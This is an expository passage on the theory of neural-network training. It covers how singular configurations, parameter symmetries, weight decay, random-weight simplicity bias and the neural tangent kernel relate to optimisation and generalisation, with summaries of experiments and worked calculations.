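To test whether singular configurations shaped a network's training, researchers can change the network so that these configurations disappear or move, then see whether training, compressibility or accuracy on new data changes. This is more direct than measuring how close a trained network lies to a subnetwork, which can't show whether the configurations affected training. The details of the change matter, because an intervention can destroy the invariant set that keeps twins identical without removing the drop in the Jacobian's rank.

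### Skip connections

Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, argue that skip connections help deep networks train partly because they remove singular configurations. In their main design, every hidden layer after the first adds its input x to its output and so computes

x′ = ReLU(Wx + b) + x

With a skip connection, unit i still passes on xᵢ when all its incoming weights are zero, so its outgoing weights still affect the function. Two units with identical incoming weights still differ, because each adds its own part of x. The added inputs also break linear dependence between units. In a purely linear layer, the skip connection only shifts the singular configurations to other values of W, because Wx + x equals (W + I)x, where I is the identity matrix.

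Some symmetry remains even in the nonlinear case, because swapping the same two units in every hidden layer at once leaves the function unchanged. With 20 layers of 128 units, a plain network has 8,128 swaps in each layer, or 162,560 in total, while the skip version has 8,128 that act on all layers together. Many practical residual networks also skip two layers at a time, so the units in between have no skip connection of their own. ResNet-18 has this design, which fits with the clusters of nearly identical neurons that Chen and colleagues found in it.

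Orhan and Pitkow trained networks of 20 hidden layers on CIFAR-100 and estimated how many directions of the loss had almost no curvature. Early in training, plain networks had the most such directions and learned slowest. Networks with skip connections from all earlier layers had the fewest and learned fastest. They also trained 100 plain networks of 30 layers that differed only in their random seeds. The worst ten had smaller incoming weights, more similar neurons and more linear dependence than the best ten. But a network that fails to learn may also fail to grow or separate its weights, so the closeness to singular configurations could be a result of poor training.

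Their controls are more informative. In one, they pulled each neuron's bias towards its own random target, which makes neurons differ without adding skip connections. This improved training, while an ordinary penalty on the biases did not. They also replaced the identity in the skip connections with other fixed matrices. Training was worse with matrices that gave different neurons more similar skip inputs, even when the initial gradients were larger.

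The second result counts against the best-known rival explanation, that skip connections only stop gradients from vanishing. Vanishing gradients still matter, because the network with random bias targets remained well behind the one with skip connections until Orhan and Pitkow added a single normalisation layer, which strengthened its gradients and closed most of the gap. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) instead attributes the success of residual networks to gradients that grow less with depth. Balduzzi and co-authors proposed in 2017 that skip connections preserve gradient structure that deep networks otherwise lose. Orhan and Pitkow leave the relative importance of these causes open.

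These experiments support the optimisation claim but provide little evidence about the simplicity claim, because Orhan and Pitkow mainly tracked training accuracy. They suggest that degeneracy may even help a network generalise once training accuracy has levelled off, but they did not test this.

### Freezing some of the weights

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) stopped neurons from being interchangeable by freezing a few of each neuron's incoming weights at random values, in a different pattern for each neuron. The frozen values have to be large to have much effect, for instance around 1 when the trainable weights start at around 0.03. An alternative method, which mixes neurons inside the activation function, worked less well.

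The change made the loss landscape look much simpler. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually produces a network that performs badly. For wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, the averaged network's loss was higher than the mean loss of the two originals by 2.64 with ordinary networks and by 0.03 with frozen weights. Lim and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones. It fell all the way along the line for 26% of 300 ordinary residual networks and for all 300 with frozen weights.

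Training itself became slower. Ordinary residual networks took 11 epochs on average to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the most strongly altered ones took up to 72. Accuracy also changed:

| Task | Ordinary: training / new data | Frozen weights: training / new data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying research papers in a citation graph | 84.6% / 71.6% | 70.7% / 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small residual networks | 74.8% / 73.8% | 64.0% / 64.0% |

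Removing swap symmetry narrowed the gap between performance on training data and on new data. If the symmetry were the main source of simplicity, removing it should have made overfitting worse. But the altered networks also fitted their training data less well, and their accuracy on new data fell in both tasks. A cleaner comparison would first match the networks on training accuracy.

Freezing also leaves singular configurations in place, although it removes the invariant set. Suppose one neuron has its first incoming weight frozen at 0.7, and another has its second frozen at −1.2. Both can still have the incoming weights (0.7, −1.2, 0.3), in which case the rank of the Jacobian drops. The next training step generally separates the two neurons, because it can change the second weight of one and the first weight of the other. The singular configuration is now far from the small initial weights.

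Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, point out that the data can also restore a symmetry. Suppose two pixels always have the same value x. A neuron with weights 0.7 and 0.1 on these pixels and a neuron with weights −0.3 and 1.1 both receive 0.8x. If the first weight of each is frozen, the two neurons can still do the same job on the data, but the second needs a trainable weight eleven times as large. Freezing therefore works by making some neurons need large trainable weights for some jobs. When the inputs vary in only a few directions, many neurons in a wide layer need trainable weights of nearly the same size for the same job, so they can still swap jobs with little change in weight size.

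Bürgin and colleagues proved that if the trainable part of the weights stays small relative to the frozen part, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to one with random, untrained features and cannot approximate certain targets well. This could explain why Lim and colleagues' most altered networks trained slowly, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of symmetry.

### Weight decay, with and without a random centre

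Weight decay favours symmetric settings in which two neurons have identical weights, unless different weights improve the fit by enough to offset the larger penalty. Replacing the neurons' weight vectors a and b with their average lowers the sum of squared weights by ‖a − b‖²/2.

The trade-off can be computed exactly for the two-layer linear network. Let w = ab be the network's strength along one mode, where a and b are the strengths of its two layers, and let s be the target strength. The penalty (γ/2)(a² + b²) is added to half the squared error. For a given w, the penalty is smallest when a and b have equal magnitude, and it then equals γ|w|. The best w is therefore s − γ if s is larger than γ, and zero otherwise. With the earlier target and γ = 0.1, this removes the mode that came from noise. Penalizing w directly with (γ/2)w², as in a single-layer network, shrinks every mode by the same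 factor and removes none.

| Target strength | Two layers with weight decay | One layer with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 |

This calculation involves no noise, yet its two-layer values match those that label noise produced in the earlier example. Weight decay, rather than gradient noise, could therefore be the cause of low rank. It is only a partial alternative to the singularity account, because its bias toward low rank here depends on the product ab, whose singular point is at a = b = 0.

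Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, break this link by letting weight decay pull the weights towards a fixed random vector c instead of towards zero:

L(θ) + γ‖θ − c‖²

Twin neurons now have different centres, so weight decay pulls their weights apart. It also pulls a neuron whose weights are all zero towards its own centre, so the neuron does not stay at zero. Under mild conditions, even a tiny c provably removes all discrete symmetries of the training objective if the penalty also weights each parameter slightly differently. But the map from weights to functions is unchanged, so every drop in the Jacobian's rank remains. The method therefore removes the critical points and invariant sets at symmetric settings but keeps the singular configurations, which makes it useful for testing which of them matters.

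| Test | Ordinary training | Random centre |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, starting with many identical neurons | Stuck at a high loss | Same final loss as from other starts |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Normal accuracy | No significant difference if c is small |
| CIFAR-100, learning without labels, last layer | 22.2% accuracy | 30.7% to 32.5% |
| Ten versions of MNIST learned in turn | Rank and accuracy fall | Both stay roughly level |

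In the third test, 70% of the eigenvalues of the last layer's outputs were almost zero with ordinary training, compared with none with the random centre. The layer before it reached about 46% accuracy in both cases, so removing the collapse reduced the accuracy gap between the two layers by roughly two fifths. The count of near-zero eigenvalues is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the random centre itself raises small eigenvalues above a fixed cut-off.

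The CIFAR-10 result is the most relevant to the simplicity claim. Generalisation remained normal when training could no longer stop at exact twins or dead neurons, so good accuracy on this task does not require an exact trap. But a small c could still leave many neurons *almost* identical, and the experiment did not count distinct neurons.

*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, a position paper (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), goes further and proposes that symmetry acts as an Occam's razor. Its clearest evidence is about *neural collapse*, the tendency of a trained classifier to give nearly identical internal responses to all images of one class. A standard ResNet-18 showed neural collapse on CIFAR-10, but removing the network's symmetries made responses within a class vary much more. In the 2024 experiments, removing symmetries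 with a small random centre left accuracy on the same task almost unchanged, so the collapsed responses may not be what makes the network generalise, though the two experiments may have used different settings.

The same paper conjectures that weight decay limits the number of distinct neurons in a layer, however wide the layer is. Decay keeps the weights inside a ball, and neurons that come too close merge, so only a limited number fit. In high dimensions, the limit given by this argument is huge. If the ball's radius is five times the merging distance and each neuron has 100 weights, more than 10⁶⁹ neurons fit. The paper reports that a better bound avoids this growth, but it proves only a special case. According to the paper, the cause in most of its examples is symmetry together with weight decay or noise, and symmetry alone may not be enough.

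### Critical points placed on purpose

If singular configurations can steer training, a designer should be able to move them and change where training ends. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, did this for linear regression. They replaced each coefficient w with a function of two trainable weights:

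w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3)

At u = 0 and v = 1, the coefficient is 1 and both of its derivatives are zero. The same is true at v = −1, where the coefficient is −1. The Jacobian of this map therefore has rank 0 at both settings.

Let g be the slope of the loss in w on one batch, and let η be the learning rate. Each SGD step multiplies u by 1 − 3ηvg. If g fluctuates enough, u shrinks to zero in a typical run, for the same reason that noise shrinks a distance in stochastic collapse. Once u is zero, each step changes v by (3ηg/2)(v² − 1), so the noise in v disappears as v approaches 1 or −1.

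Aladrah and colleagues tested the design on a physics model with 1,770 unknown couplings, each equal to 1 or −1, and only 1,062 measurements. Ordinary regression can fit these measurements in infinitely many ways, and its average error per coupling was about 0.5. The designed network recovered every coupling almost exactly in all ten runs, as did a standard regression with an explicit penalty for values other than 1 and −1.

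The success also depended on factors other than the parametrisation. The designed network received fresh random errors in its targets at every step, and the authors chose its learning rate and noise level by comparing its answers with the true couplings. The true values were also exactly the ones it was built to favour. Still, the experiment is good evidence that noise and singular configurations together can determine which of many perfect fits training finds. It also shows that the resulting bias need not be toward simplicity, since these singular configurations favour coefficients of size 1, while those of an ordinary product uv favour zero.

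The same paper shows that, for the product w = uv, a step of SGD multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²g², whereas gradient flow would preserve it. With η = 0.1 and g = 1, this difference shrinks by 1% per step. Finite steps can therefore remove the obstacle that keeps gradient flow away from dead neurons, even without weight decay. The shrinkage stops once g reaches zero.

### Random weights and simple functions

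A preference for simple functions can exist before any training. For example, a neuron with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, might output 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ conceivable functions. Yet if the weights have random signs, all seven are negative with probability 1/128, and the neuron then computes the simplest function, which outputs 0 for every input. This neuron has no spare copy and its weights are typical, so the preference does not depend on subnetworks.

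Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found in 2018 that random weights in multilayer networks also produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. They measured simplicity by how well a function's list of outputs compresses. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) continues this work and shows that larger random weights weaken the bias toward simple functions. Networks with these larger weights still produce much simpler functions than those picked uniformly at random, but the weaker bias is not enough for good generalisation on simple targets.

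The reason is that complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Suppose there are 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, each with a probability proportional to 2^(−0.8K). One function of complexity 20 is 2⁸⁰ times as likely as one of complexity 120, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of complexity 120, so together they are about a million times as likely. Each training label rules out roughly half of these complex functions, so it takes about 20 labels to cancel their advantage. If each function's probability were instead proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two groups would be equally likely before any labels are seen.

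The preference for simple functions also depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024), by Teney and co-authors, reports that random networks are biased towards simple functions when they contain components such as ReLU, skip connections and layer normalisation, and that other designs can favour complex functions. The result for skip connections is hard to explain by singularities alone, because skip connections remove many singular configurations.

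### Searching without gradients

Chiang and co-authors (2023) tested whether networks need gradient descent to generalize well. One of their methods draws random weights until a network fits every training example. This search is practical only for small training sets, where the networks it found did about as well on new data as networks trained by SGD. The result agrees with the comparisons between SGD and Bayesian sampling. Because the method has no training path, slow passage near saddles and attraction by noise can't explain the result.

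There can still be extra volume around subnetworks when weights take only discrete values. Take a network with 50 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, in which every weight takes one of 16 values, including zero. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons can classify all the data correctly. The large network computes the same function if three of its neurons copy the small network and the other 97 have zero outgoing weights. This fixes 3 × 51 + 97 = 250 of the 5,100 weights. The remaining 4,850 can take any of the 16 values.

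A random draw therefore succeeds with a probability of at least 16⁻²⁵⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This is far too small for an actual search, but it determines what such a search would find. A network with error rate ε fits n examples with a probability of about e^(−εn). For n = 10,000, a network with an error rate above about 7% is less likely to fit all the examples than a random draw is to produce a correct network. Each further spare neuron adds 51 weights to the network but only one to the 250 in the exponent.

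Buzaglo and co-authors proved a general result of this kind in 2024. In their setting, the number of examples that a random perfect fit needs to generalize depends mainly on the size of the smallest network that can represent the target function. For networks like these, the bias of random weights toward simple functions and the extra volume of degenerate weights are the same effect, but for the single neuron with seven inputs they are different.

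Peleg and Hein (2024) found a case where random search and SGD disagree. On small training sets, wider networks were more accurate when trained by SGD, but not when found by random search. Greater depth reduced accuracy with both methods. Volume alone therefore does not explain the benefit of width, which must come from something in gradient training. The comparison does not show whether singular configurations are involved.

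### Wide networks that barely move

In a very wide network with standard random weights, training can fit the data while changing each weight only slightly. The Jacobian J then stays almost constant. Let e be the list of errors on the training examples. Gradient flow gives

de/dt = −Ke, where K = JJᵀ

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced K in 2018 as the *neural tangent kernel*, and this style of training is called the *kernel regime*. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that decays independently, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. Smooth patterns usually have the largest eigenvalues. Basri and co-authors showed in 2019 that, for a two-layer ReLU network with biases and inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvalue for a wave with k cycles falls roughly like 1/k². A wave with ten cycles therefore takes about a hundred times as long to learn as a wave with one.

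Gradient flow reaches the fit that changes the weights least among those the fixed Jacobian allows. Rapid oscillations between the training examples would need large weight changes, so the learned function tends to vary smoothly between them.

The kernel regime offers a competing explanation to the singularity account because it does not require the weights to approach a singular configuration. The random neurons start out different and stay different, and the rank of J need not drop. The effective width stays at the full width even though the function is smooth, so a network can be simple when measured by frequency but complex when measured by its number of units.

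The kernel regime, however, applies to different training conditions from those that Zhang and colleagues studied. The stages they described arise from small or low-rank initial weights, which lead training away from the kernel regime. The regime also assumes a fixed Jacobian, and this is a bad approximation near a twin or dead neuron, where second-order effects dominate. Practical networks usually learn new features, which the kernel regime excludes.

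### Structure in the data

Data can make a trained network look degenerate even when training doesn't favor degenerate weights. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 entries but all lie in a ten-dimensional subspace. The incoming weights of each first-layer neuron can then change in 990 independent directions without affecting the output on the data. This is true at every weight setting, including those with no spare neuron. The gradient for these weights is a combination of inputs, so it never changes them along these directions. Weight decay shrinks their components in these directions towards zero, and the first weight matrix ends up with a rank of about ten. An engineer could compress the matrix heavily, even though training never approached a subnetwork.

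Simple targets have a similar effect, as the teacher–student experiments showed. Replacing the labels with random ones, while keeping the inputs and architecture the same, separates the effect of the target from a preference for simplicity in training. Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors did this in 2016 and found that standard image networks could still fit the training set, so training does not impose simplicity strongly enough to stop networks from fitting random labels.

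But the data can't fully explain good generalisation. The same networks could fit the correct labels on the training images and label all other images arbitrarily, but they normally don't. The architecture, the initial weights or the training method must therefore favour some perfect fits over others. Counting distinct neurons after training on true and random labels, with the same inputs and weight decay, would show how much of a network's apparent simplicity depends on the task.
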